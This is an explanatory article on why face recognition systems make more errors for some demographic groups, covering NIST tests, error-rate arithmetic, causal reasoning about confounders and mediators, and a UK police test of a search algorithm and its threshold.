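# Diagnosing why a model behaves differently across groups or contexts: the case of face recognition

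## How face recognition makes errors, and the gaps that need explaining

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces, usually to decide whether two of them show the same person. People use it to unlock their phones, airports use it to check travellers against their passports, and police forces use it to try to identify strangers in pictures. It makes more mistakes for some groups of people than for others. A group gap is a difference in an error rate between two groups on the same system.

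The gaps are well documented, but their causes are much less settled because the groups differ in several ways at once. They differ in their faces, in how cameras capture them, in how they dress and do their hair, and in how many photographs of them developers had when they built the software.

### One comparison, from camera to decision

Take a traveller at an automated passport gate. The gate has to decide whether the person standing there is the person in the passport photo. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs free public tests of these systems, breaks the job into roughly these steps:

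1. A camera takes a picture. Many systems check its quality at once and ask for another if it is too poor.
2. A detector finds the face in the picture and aligns it.
3. The matcher, the software at the centre of the system, turns the aligned face into a list of numbers called an embedding (engineers also say "template" or "feature vector").
4. The matcher compares this embedding with one from the passport photo and produces a similarity score. Higher means more alike.
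5. The system compares the score with a threshold. At or above the threshold it declares a match, and below it declares two different people.

The third step normally uses a neural network. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, stress that this network has no built-in information about any particular person. The developer trains it on many photographs with identity labels, and it must then produce useful embeddings for people whose photographs it has usually never processed.

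Similarity scores have no common scale. One developer's scores run from 0 to 1, another's from 300 to 10,000, and none of them is a probability that the two faces belong to one person. Grother illustrates this with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision gave the pair 0.4118, which was a strong match because fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would score that high. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave the same pair a higher score, 0.562, but this was a failed match because about one in 500 pairs of strangers would score at least that high on that algorithm.

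The system's errors therefore depend heavily on the threshold. The system's owner sets it as a matter of policy, often on the supplier's advice, and almost always uses a single value for everybody. A gate usually cannot adjust the threshold for the person standing in front of it.

Errors can also occur before any comparison. If the camera or the detector fails, the system produces no embedding and no score. The failure-to-acquire rate is the share of people for whom the system obtains no usable image. Grother and colleagues ask anyone who reports a gap between groups to name the stage at which it arose. Their own tests start from stored photographs, so they include no data on how people interacted with the camera.

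### The two errors

Two images of the same person form a genuine pair. Two images of different people form an impostor pair, a slightly unfortunate name, since nobody need be pretending to be anyone. A false match is an impostor pair that scores at or above the threshold, and a false non-match is a genuine pair that scores below it. To measure how often each happens, a tester runs the matcher on a large number of pairs with known identities and counts:

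$$\text{FMR} = \frac{\text{impostor pairs scoring at or above the threshold}}{\text{all impostor pairs}}$$

$$\text{FNMR} = \frac{\text{genuine pairs scoring below the threshold}}{\text{all genuine pairs}}$$

FMR is the false match rate and FNMR is the false non-match rate. Raising the threshold lowers FMR and raises FNMR, so neither figure means much alone. After a false non-match at the passport gate, an honest traveller has to try again or walk to the staffed desk. A false match lets somebody through on another person's passport.

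FMR also depends heavily on which strangers the tester pairs up. Two people picked at random usually differ in age, sex or ancestry, which makes them easy to tell apart. Grother and colleagues cite a Department of Homeland Security study of a leading commercial algorithm in which pairing strangers by age, sex and race gave an FMR about a hundred times higher than random pairing did. NIST therefore compares people of the same sex, similar age and the same region of birth. Its FMR for Nigerian women over 65 is the rate at which the system confuses two such women.

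The well-known 2018 study "Gender Shades" tested gender classification, which differs from face recognition because a gender classifier sorts a single image into fixed categories and never compares two faces. Grother and colleagues complain that critics have widely cited such results against face recognition, which those studies did not evaluate.

### Verification and search

The passport gate performs one-to-one verification, in which the traveller claims an identity and the system checks only that claim. One-to-many search works without a claimed identity. The system compares a new photograph, the probe, with a whole gallery of enrolled faces and returns the entries that score at or above the threshold.

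Search makes small false match rates matter. The usual measure is the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches for people who are absent from the gallery that nevertheless return somebody. If a search amounts to N independent one-to-one comparisons, then

$$\text{FPIR} = 1 - (1 - \text{FMR})^N \approx N \times \text{FMR}$$

where the approximation holds as long as the product is small. Grother's example is a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and an algorithm with an FMR of one in a million. Each innocent visitor then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of triggering an alarm. With 10,000 visitors a day, that makes about five false alarms daily.

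Because of this multiplication, a gap in FMR between groups produces a gap in their false alarms. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) uses an example gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, with an FMR of 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and no false matches between women and men. If 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the gallery are searched against it, the approximate formula gives 200 false alarms for the women and 8 for the men, although women make up a fifth of the gallery.

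Not all search software behaves like this. Some developers adjust each score using the rest of the gallery, or search an index without making every comparison, and a few products keep FPIR roughly constant as the gallery grows. In 2019 Grother and colleagues found several search algorithms with no detectable gap in false positives between groups. Gaps in one-to-one matching usually carry over to search, but an auditor has to test the search system itself to find out whether they do.

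Police investigators often search without a threshold. The system then returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, even if the right person is not in the gallery. In that case every candidate is wrong, and a human reviewer has to reject them all. As of March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that involved a misidentification by face recognition.

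### How large the gaps are

NIST published its main study of gaps between groups in December 2019. Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four collections in government use: mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshot collection included each person's race, so for the others the researchers used country of birth as a stand-in.

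FMR often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while FNMR usually varied by a factor of less than 3. In the immigration application photos, FMR was highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. It was two to five times higher in women than in men for most algorithms, and it rose in children and the elderly. The best-known exceptions were a number of algorithms from Chinese developers, which had low FMRs on East Asian faces. FNMR had a much less stable pattern. It depended on the algorithm, and the groups with the highest rates changed with the type of photograph.

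Those figures are now seven years old. NIST has kept running the tests, but it has split the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) into one programme for recognition (FRTE) and another for other kinds of face analysis (FATE), as its *Face Technology Evaluations* explains. In mid-2022, NIST's tables divided the worst-off group's error rate by the geometric mean of all groups' rates, an average suited to ratios. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported that this ratio was between 1 and 2 for almost every algorithm's FNMR, but ranged from just over 6 to more than 300 for FMR.

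Overall accuracy has improved a great deal. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms in 2026. Even a 2014 photo with his head turned 90 degrees returned the portrait in first place with a high score. Ordinary products are also accurate. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes an algorithm that ranked only 112th of more than 350 on border photographs in the one-to-one test, but still missed just 1.1% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in a million.

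The gaps have persisted despite that improvement. At the end of 2025, NIST reported that leading algorithms were very accurate and increasingly tolerant of poor images, but that their errors were still generally uneven across demographic groups, with much larger gaps in false positives than in false negatives. In August 2026, *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) described the top developers as converging on the mature benchmarks and competing more on demographics and difficult capture. After the September update, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that the leaders had changed but the disparities remained.

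The size of the gaps is easier to see in a single algorithm. Grother's talk includes one from Innovatrics, dated March 2023, with its threshold set at a nominal FMR of 3 in 100,000. The actual rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65, more than 200 times higher. These groups differ in country, sex and age, and they are among the easiest and hardest groups, respectively. Among men aged 20 to 35 alone, the West African rates were still roughly ten to fifteen times the Polish rate.

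NIST's search results contain gaps of the same order. In the examples NIST picks out, one FPIR for East Asian women is about 200 times the figure for Eastern European women, and one for West African women is about 19 times that figure. With another algorithm, no group's FPIR is more than three times the figure for Eastern European women. The gallery's uneven makeup distorts these ratios, because more entries mean more chances of a false match. It holds 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. NIST roughly corrects for this by dividing each group's rate by its number of gallery entries. Doing so here reduces the 200-fold gap to about 60-fold and raises the 19-fold gap to about 50-fold.

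The contrast between "a factor of 100" for FMR and "a factor of 3" for FNMR also deserves some suspicion, for two reasons.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* takes the best and worst false match rates (FMR) from 50 groups (five regions, five age bands, two sexes), but takes the best and worst false non-match rates (FNMR) from regions of birth only. Using more and finer groups tends to produce a more extreme worst case.

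The other is arithmetic. Operators want false matches to be very rare, so they set the threshold far out in the tail of the impostor scores, where a small shift in scores multiplies the number of false matches. Suppose, for illustration, that scores follow a bell curve. If one group's impostor scores are one standard deviation higher than another's, an FMR of 3 in 100,000 becomes about 40 times larger. If a group's genuine scores are one standard deviation lower, an FNMR of 1% becomes only about 9 times larger. Real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, but a large ratio in FMR can come from a fairly modest difference in how the matcher scores two groups.

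The FMR gaps still matter, because the ratio determines who gets the false alarms. But the size of a ratio is a poor guide to the size of its cause.

### Why NIST expects two different causes

A false non-match occurs when two pictures of the same person get too low a similarity score. The score drops when the person's appearance has changed or one of the pictures is bad. NIST's demographics page describes two ways photography alone can produce a gap between groups. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, or too much light can overexpose fair skin. And if nobody adjusts the camera for a very tall or very short person, the face appears tilted up or down.

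False match rates differ between groups even in well-lit frontal portraits, so bad photography cannot fully explain the difference. NIST observes that impostor scores tend to be higher for two strangers from one group than for two strangers from another. It says this can happen when a group is under-represented in the training images.

The 2025 explainer makes the stronger, unqualified claim that the FMR gaps occur because developers do not train on diverse data and do not train their algorithms to equalise false positives. That may well be right, but it cannot be established by NIST's tests, which treat algorithms as black boxes. Large gaps in good portraits show that a gap can occur without poor images, but not that training data is the reason.

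False matches and false non-matches aren't completely separate problems. Grother shows that shrinking a face to 32 by 24 pixels can give two strangers a high similarity score, and that turning the head sideways can raise both error rates. NIST acknowledges that poor photographs may widen or narrow a gap in false match rates, depending on the algorithm, and that nobody has fully characterised the effect.

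The 2019 study listed "Analyze cause and effect" among the things it did not do. It did not try to explain the technical reasons for its results. It also did not relate errors to skin tone, partly because software that estimates skin tone might have group gaps of its own. In the mugshots, black people had the *lowest* FNMR, but the study warned that this might have nothing to do with race, because the time between a person's two photographs may have differed between groups, and ageing strongly affects false non-matches.

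### The explanations in dispute

Researchers have put forward five main explanations for group gaps:

- **Threshold.** One fixed threshold falls at a different point in each group's range of scores, so the same rule produces different error rates.
- **Image quality.** Cameras and lighting capture some groups' faces with worse exposure, contrast or sharpness.
- **Pose.** People in some groups more often appear with the head turned or tilted, for instance because a fixed camera is at the wrong height for them.
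- **Cosmetics and hairstyle.** Make-up changes how a face looks and hair hides part of it, and habits in both differ between groups.
- **Training data.** The matcher learned from too few faces of some groups, or from an unsuitable selection of them, and separates people in those groups less well.

More than one of these can be true of the same system, and what explains a gap in FNMR may not explain a gap in FMR.

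Sorting them out requires three terms from the study of causes, which an everyday example can introduce. Suppose we want to know whether drinking coffee in the evening makes people tired the next morning, and a survey finds that evening coffee drinkers are more tired.

A *confounder* influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, creating a misleading association between them. For example, a work deadline can lead people to drink coffee in the evening, and it tires them whether or not they drink it. A survey could then find that evening coffee drinkers are more tired, even if coffee has no effect.

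A *mediator* is something through which a cause acts. Here, lost sleep would be the mediator, because coffee shortens sleep and short sleep makes people tired. A researcher who compared only people who slept equally long would therefore remove much of coffee's effect on tiredness.

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to one thing while everything else stays the same. The researcher could toss a coin for each person to decide whether to serve coffee or decaf, using identical cups. Deadlines would then no longer affect who drank what, so a difference in tiredness between two large groups would have to come from the coffee.

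NIST's tables are like the survey. NIST uses photographs that offices, police stations and airports took for their own purposes, and it runs the algorithms exactly as developers submit them.

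## Turning "why is there a gap?" into a question that can be tested

NIST's tables show which groups get more errors. The question of why can mean several different things, and evidence that answers one version may be useless for another, so anyone investigating the gap first has to decide which version they are asking.

Suppose an auditor finds that an airport's passport gates wrongly reject 2% of women and 1% of men. The auditor might want to know any of these:

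- **The group question.** Would the gate have rejected this woman if she had been a man?
- **The feature question.** Would it have rejected her if one thing had been different, such as the lighting?
- **The equalising question.** Would the gap shrink if women and men stood in the same mix of good and poor light?

The feature question and the equalising question can have different answers, although they are easy to confuse. The invented figures below describe three airports where FNMR is 1% in good light for everybody and higher in poor light.

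| Airport | Share in poor light (women / men) | FNMR in poor light (women / men) | Overall FNMR (women / men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% / 20% | 5% / 5% | 1.8% / 1.8% |
| B | 40% / 10% | 5% / 5% | 2.6% / 1.4% |
| C | 20% / 20% | 9% / 5% | 2.6% / 1.8% |

Poor light causes errors at all three airports, but it causes no gap between women and men at airport A. At airport B, women are photographed in poor light more often than men, and giving them the men's mix of lighting would lower their error rate to 1.4% and close the gap. The same change would have no effect at airport C, where women and men already get the same mix. Poor light there is more likely to cause an error when the picture is of a woman, so the gap closes only if everyone is photographed in good light or the matcher is improved to work in poor light.

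The feature question is the easiest to test. The auditor photographs the same people under two lamps and compares the scores. A clear difference supports buying better lamps. To answer the equalising question, the auditor also needs to know how much poor light each group gets and how much it harms each group's pictures. If the answer is yes, that supports fixing whatever makes conditions unequal, for example with a camera that moves to the traveller's height.

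The group question matters most to the rejected woman, and an answer might show whether the matcher itself needs changing. But taking new photographs can't answer it, because there is no male version of her to photograph. Auditors can instead compare her with a similar man, which requires deciding what counts as similar, or edit her picture, which requires deciding what to edit.

### Drawing the causes

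A causal diagram helps with those decisions. It is a set of arrows, each meaning that a change in the first thing would change the second. For a higher FNMR in women, a plausible diagram has these paths:

- gender → makeup → image → score
- gender → hairstyle → image → score
- gender → height → camera angle → image → score
- gender → anything else about the face → image → score

"Image" in the diagram means a pair of images, the passport photo and the gate photo, and makeup probably hurts matching most when the traveller wears it in only one of them. The diagram is a hypothesis, and the missing arrows are part of that hypothesis. For example, it has no arrow from gender to lighting, and that omission would be wrong at airport B.

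Makeup lies on a path from gender to the score, so it is a mediator. The part of gender's effect that passes through makeup is an indirect effect, and the part that passes through none of the named mediators is the direct effect.

Suppose makeup raises anyone's FNMR from 1% to 3%, and half of the women and none of the men wear it. Women then have an FNMR of 2% and men 1%. An auditor who mistakes makeup for a confounder and adjusts for it compares women and men without makeup, finds an FNMR of 1% in both groups, and may report that gender makes no difference. Yet women at the gate are still rejected twice as often as men. As with sleep in the coffee example, the adjustment has removed the effect under study. The comparison supports only the narrower claim that the gap arises through makeup. It also includes no men with makeup, so it cannot show whether makeup would raise men's FNMR as much.

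*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) retells the textbook case, graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap arose because women more often applied to departments with many applicants per place, and it vanished within departments. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal diagrams, treats choice of department as a mediator. On that view, comparing applicants within departments isolates the direct effect of sex on admission, but women were still admitted at a lower rate overall.

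The auditor should, by contrast, control for a true confounder. Suppose the test images come from two offices. One has good cameras and an FNMR of 1% for every group, and the other has bad cameras and an FNMR of 4% for every group. The good office supplied 80% of group X's images, and the bad office supplied 80% of group Y's. Overall, group X has an FNMR of 1.6% and group Y has 3.4%. The office affects both image quality and which group an image is likely to show, so the auditor should compare the groups within each office. The gap then disappears, as it should, because it came from the makeup of the test set.

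The same variable can be a confounder or a mediator. If an airport has put its worst cameras in the terminal that handles flights from West Africa, West African travellers get worse pictures because of where the airport sends them. The terminal is then a mediator, and adjusting for it would hide an effect of the airport's decisions. Health researchers have a similar problem with income and education. According to *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities*, a person's socioeconomic position at birth may confound the effect of race, because earlier history shaped it, but adjusting for later circumstances may remove part of the effect of race.

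As a rough test, an auditor can ask whether people in the group would encounter the same condition in real use. If they would, the condition helps explain the errors on that group. If it exists only in the test set, the auditor should remove it.

### Which images survive to be counted

Selection bias arises when the way images get into a test distorts the comparison. Quality checks at the camera invite it.

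FNMR can hide a gap because it excludes people whose images were never acquired. Imagine 1,000 travellers from each of two groups. The camera gets no usable image of 100 people in group X and 10 in group Y. Among the rest, the matcher wrongly rejects 9 of 900 in group X and 10 of 990 in group Y, so FNMR is about 1% in both groups. But 109 people in group X failed to get through the gate, against 20 in group Y. The gap is in the failure-to-acquire rate, and anyone who analyses only the usable images will miss it.

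Selection can also create a gap. Suppose a fifth of the images in each group are blurry, and FNMR is 1% for sharp images and 6% for blurry ones. Both groups then have an overall FNMR of 2%. Suppose a quality check then rejects all of group Y's blurry images but, because it works badly on group X, none of group X's. FNMR falls to 1% in group Y and stays at 2% in group X. The check causes the entire difference, since the matcher treats the two groups identically. Group Y's lower FNMR doesn't show that it gets better service, because the check turned away a fifth of its members or made them try again.

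The remedy is to start counting people when they step up to the camera and to report how many from each group are lost at each stage. This can't be done with NIST's stored photographs.

### Can race or gender be a cause at all?

The group question also faces an objection that more evidence would not resolve. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland proposed that something counts as a cause only if an experimenter could in principle assign it to a subject. An experimenter can assign lighting but not race or sex. Holland's *Causation and Race* (2003) therefore argues that researchers are wrong to interpret as causal the "race effects" from regressions, the standard statistical method for relating an outcome to several variables at once. Race still has a role on this account, because the effects of real causes can differ between racial groups. At Airport C, for example, lighting is the cause, and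 it does more harm in one group than in the other. An auditor who accepts Holland's view has to drop the group question but can still ask the feature question separately for each group.

Pearl and other theorists reject Holland's restriction and say that an imagined change is enough to define a cause. Most practical replies try to meet the restriction instead.

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, treat somebody's perception of a trait as the cause, rather than the trait itself. An experimenter can't change a job applicant's race, but can change what an employer believes it to be. In a well-known experiment, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) used invented résumés to measure racial discrimination in callbacks. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously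 hard social science problem* (2023) uses this experiment as its example. A perception also happens at a definite time, so the researcher can tell which variables came before it. Greiner (2006) acknowledges in *Causation and Manipulation, V* that the approach works for a particular jury or firm, but not for "the public" or all the employers in a country, where it is unclear whose perception would change, or when.

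Although a passport gate is a particular decision-maker, its matcher receives only an image, with no name to swap. Editing the face until it looks male would change many features at once, and each could affect the score for a different reason. The perception approach is much better suited to the people who work with the software, such as the officer who deals with rejected travellers or the police reviewer who goes through a list of candidates.

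Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, divide race into elements, some of which researchers can vary or can compare among people of the same group. In their lecture slides *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, Wasow and Sen (2025) call this a partial solution and advise choosing an element that is relevant to the question and can be changed. They also report that skin tone explains more economic variation than ethnoracial categories do in Haiti, while the categories play a larger role in Guatemala, so an element that matters in one place may not matter in another. For face recognition, the elements would include skin tone, hairstyle, makeup and height, and researchers could ask about each of these features instead of asking a single question about the group that can't be answered.

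The third reply is to stop asking about the effect of race. Building on earlier work by VanderWeele and Robinson, Jackson and VanderWeele (2017), in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, ask how much of a disparity would remain if some other factor had the same distribution in both groups. This equalising question can be answered without deciding whether race is a cause, but we have to state precisely what to equalise, as their example shows.

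The study covered black and white men in the United States who were 14 to 22 years old in 1979. By 2006 or 2007, the black men's hourly wages were 0.41 lower on a logarithmic scale, or about a third lower. Giving black men the white men's distribution of childhood socioeconomic status would reduce the gap from 0.41 to 0.30. Next, equalising scores on a school-skills test between black and white men with the same childhood status would reduce it to 0.11. This second step doesn't change the low scores that go with a poor childhood, which black men were more likely to have had. Equalising test scores between black and white men overall, without changing childhood status, would reduce the original gap to 0.14, though with a wide margin of error. These estimates assume that the researchers measured everything that influences both test scores and wages.

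The same choice arises with height and camera angle at a passport gate. Suppose a fixed camera catches short people at a bad angle, and women are shorter on average. Equalising the angle among people of the same height would achieve almost nothing, because a short woman would get a short man's angle, which is just as bad. Equalising it across all heights means moving the camera. An auditor who reports that camera angle explains little of the gap may have tested the first change when they should have tested the second.

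Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise an objection that bears on all three replies. Causal diagrams assume that each arrow represents a separate mechanism, so that one could be changed while the others stay the same. They argue that social categories can't be separated in this way, and use Catholicism as an analogy. A Catholic can skip Mass, but it makes little sense to ask for the effect of Catholicism apart from Mass, the Pope and the resurrection, since these are what make it Catholicism. They *constitute* it, as hydrogen and oxygen constitute water, rather than being its effects. Similarly, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue, the social patterns that a diagram draws as effects of sex are often part of what sex is as a social status. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, likewise concludes that asking "what if this person's race were different?"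 can rest on an incoherent theory of what race is.

Switching to perceptions does not avoid the objection. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that perceiving someone's race often involves perceiving other things, such as social class, so a researcher who holds class fixed may be removing part of the perception under study. The 2020 paper's objection to equalising is that a world with equal distributions may not show whether a practice discriminates in this one.

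For a face matcher, this objection is strong against the group question and against any claim that gender "itself" has no effect once makeup is accounted for. It is much weaker against the claim that a particular lamp or lipstick lowers a similarity score by a certain amount, because the matcher computes that score from pixels, regardless of what lipstick means socially. The social meaning becomes important when somebody has to judge the gap.

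### Does explaining a gap excuse it?

Suppose makeup and hairstyle explained an entire gap in FNMR, which could be tested with photographs matched on appearance. Would the gap still be a fault of the system?

A supplier could make a decent case that it is not. The matcher applies one rule to everyone, and a man wearing the same makeup would have the same trouble if makeup affects his matches in the same way. People can change their makeup and hair. Some information is also missing from the picture. If hair covers half of a face, no software can compare the hidden half. Phenomenal World (2019) describes the general form of this reasoning, in which factors other than race may "legitimately" account for a difference in outcomes.

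However, the airport bought the gates for travellers as they are. Makeup and long hair are ordinary among them, so a gate that works poorly for people with either will work poorly for many women on an ordinary day. Appearance also isn't always a free choice, since some employers expect makeup and some religions require people to cover their hair. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, there is little difference anyway between burdening women and burdening people for looking the way women usually do. An auditor who adjusts for makeup and then declares the system fair is applying an unstated view about who deserves equal treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out in the 2024 paper that researchers often do this when they decide what to hold fixed.

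The case against the supplier seems stronger, at least as a default, because the explanation identifies where the errors arise but doesn't show that they were unavoidable. Jackson and VanderWeele define a health disparity as a difference that people consider both unnecessary and unjust, and an auditor can test the "unnecessary" half. If a rival matcher has no gap on the same images, makeup did not make the errors unavoidable. If every matcher fails on faces half hidden by hair, the airport can still take a second picture after asking travellers to move their hair. Whether the traveller or the airport should go to that trouble is a question of fairness, which the auditor can't answer from error rates. In the meantime, the auditor can report that makeup explains the gap and still list the gap as a defect.

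## Checking the threshold, the labels and the sample first

Some gaps depend on how the owner set up the system, and others come from mistakes in the test. An auditor can check for both with the scores and labels already on file, so it makes sense to do this before taking new photographs.

### What the threshold can and cannot explain

Suppose a matcher's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Genuine pairs score 6 on average in both groups. Impostor pairs, which show two different people, score 0 on average in group A and 0.5 in group B.

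| Threshold | FMR, group A | FMR, group B | Ratio | FNMR, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.62% | 4.6 | 0.135% |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.023% | about 7 | 2.3% |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 increases the ratio between the groups' false match rates by more than half, but group B's excess falls from about 486 false matches per 100,000 impostor pairs to about 20. An auditor could correctly report that the gap grew or that it almost vanished, depending on whether they measured it as a ratio or a difference.

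Giving group B its own threshold can close the gap in false matches, but it opens one in false non-matches. At a threshold of 4.5, group B has the same FMR as group A has at 4, but its FNMR rises from 2.3% to 6.7%, while group A's stays at 2.3%. No pair of thresholds can close both gaps, because the average genuine and impostor scores are 6 points apart in group A and only 5.5 apart in group B.

Suppose group B's genuine scores were also half a point higher, averaging 6.5. A threshold of 4.5 would then give group B the same two error rates as group A, so the single threshold would be the whole problem.

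The auditor can set a separate threshold for each group so that all groups have the same FMR, then compare their FNMRs. If the FNMRs are equal, one group's scores are just higher overall. If they differ, the matcher separates people in one group less well, and changing thresholds only trades false matches for false non-matches.

Group-specific thresholds require someone to decide which group each person belongs to. A passport lists sex and date of birth, but usually not ethnicity. Software could estimate ethnicity from the face, but each mistake would lead to the wrong threshold, and mistakes might be more common for some groups. Many people would also object to a gate that openly applies a stricter rule to them because of their race.

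When a person is not in a gallery of 1,000 people from their own group, the chance that a search for them returns at least one false match at threshold 4 is about 3% in group A and 21% in group B. At threshold 3, the chances rise to 74% and 99.8%, so the ratio between the groups is much closer to 1, but only because most searches in both groups return a false match.

These figures assume that the 1,000 comparisons are independent, but they may not be, since they all use the same photograph. If a tenth of the people in group B accounted for all of its false matches, the group's FMR would still be 0.023%, but the average chance of a false match in a search would be about 9% instead of 21%. NIST also warns that the calculation does not fit every search algorithm, because some do not make separate comparisons.

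In Grother's talk, the Innovatrics algorithm, at a single threshold, falsely matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 1,550 pairs of Ghanaian men in the same age range. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, shifting one curve by about 0.7 standard deviations would be enough to produce that fifteenfold gap.

The threshold can therefore make a gap look huge or tiny, but it doesn't explain why strangers in one group get higher scores. That shift needs another explanation, such as too few of the group's faces in the training data.

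### The British police test

A dispute over software used by British police was largely about the threshold. The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run around 25,000 face searches a month on it. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, often a still from CCTV, and an algorithm from the company Cognitec returns the faces that score highest.

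The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test this algorithm, and published the results in December 2025. The test, reported in the laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), used photographs of 401 volunteers recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. The photographs were custody-style portraits, smartphone pictures, ordinary camera pictures and selfies. The gallery held about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers from six groups defined by ethnicity and sex.

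With no threshold, the algorithm put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery. The testers also ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the gallery.

Each cell in the table below gives two percentages. The first is the false positive identification rate (FPIR) in those 3,914 searches. The second is the hit rate, the share of searches for people in the gallery that returned the right person above the threshold and among the top two candidates.

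| Group | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.0 / 96.9 | 0.0 / 98.8 | 3.0 / 99.2 | 20.9 / 100 | 48.0 / 100 |
| Asian men | 0.0 / 99.0 | 0.4 / 99.6 | 5.3 / 99.6 | 15.8 / 100 | 38.6 / 100 |
| Black women | 0.0 / 90.1 | 1.2 / 98.0 | 9.9 / 99.4 | 38.5 / 99.5 | 71.6 / 99.7 |
| Black men | 0.0 / 83.0 | 0.0 / 95.3 | 0.4 / 98.9 | 6.2 / 99.5 | 26.8 / 99.9 |
| White women | 0.0 / 92.1 | 0.0 / 96.8 | 0.1 / 98.6 | 3.2 / 98.9 | 14.9 / 99.5 |
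| White men | 0.0 / 90.5 | 0.0 / 97.0 | 0.0 / 98.8 | 1.6 / 99.3 | 8.4 / 99.8 |

The group that fares worst depends on both the threshold and the type of error. At a threshold of 0.90 there are no false positives, but the algorithm misses 17% of black men who are in the gallery, the highest miss rate of any group, and only 1% of Asian men. At 0.80, black men have a far lower false positive identification rate (FPIR) than black women or Asian men, so a single figure for "black people" would hide the difference between black men and black women. At 0.70 there are almost no misses, but 72% of searches for black women return a stranger.

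The table also allows a rough trial of group-specific thresholds. At 0.75, FPIR is 38.5% for black women and 1.6% for white men. Raising the threshold to 0.85 for black women would cut their FPIR to 1.2% but lower their hit rate by 1.5 percentage points. Their miss rate would then be 2.0%, against 0.7% for white men, which suggests that the algorithm both gives black women higher scores and tells them apart somewhat less well. These are good photographs, and the loss in hit rate could be much larger on CCTV stills.

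Choosing a threshold by ethnicity is also difficult in practice, because the officer doesn't know who is in the picture and would have to guess their ethnicity. The police could instead attach the threshold to the people in the database, whose details they already record.

### What the police did with the threshold

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports from internal documents that police chiefs learned of the gap in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the gap. It reversed the order the next month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

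DESIblitz quoted the police lead for the database, who defended the reversal as a way to protect the public from people who could cause harm and said reissued training and guidance would deal with the bias.

The fall from 56% to 14% means that the higher threshold removed most of the candidate lists, but we can't tell from this how many of those lists contained the right person. The laboratory test is only limited evidence that most of the lost leads were false. Even its strictest setting found 92% of the people who were in the gallery, but the volunteers' photographs were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. A blurred CCTV still could get a low score even against the right person. To find out how many of the lost leads were correct, the police would need a sample of past searches in which they later established who the person was.

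Ministers first heard about the bias in October 2024, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Home Office received the final report in April 2025 and published an updated version that December. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the problem until the week before, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

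The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, but the Home Office said the hit rate at "the operational setting" was over 99%. In the laboratory's results, the overall hit rate was 91.9% at a threshold of 0.90, 97.4% at 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so the police were probably using 0.80 or lower, where the gaps in false positives are plain. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test gallery, which would normally mean more false positives at the same threshold.

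The people at risk from those false positives are those in the database, who may become suspects because they resemble someone else. Their risk depends partly on who the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who would appear as the top false candidate at a threshold of 0.70. Black women made up 37% of these candidates when each group had the same number of searches, but only 9% when searches were in proportion to arrests.

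The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the search pictures can matter more than bias in the algorithm. This is true of the raw shares, but black women made up only about 1% of the arrests used in the calculation and 9% of the false candidates, about nine times their share of arrests. White men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the false candidates. Figures for the real database won't match these exactly, because the test gallery had equal numbers from each group.

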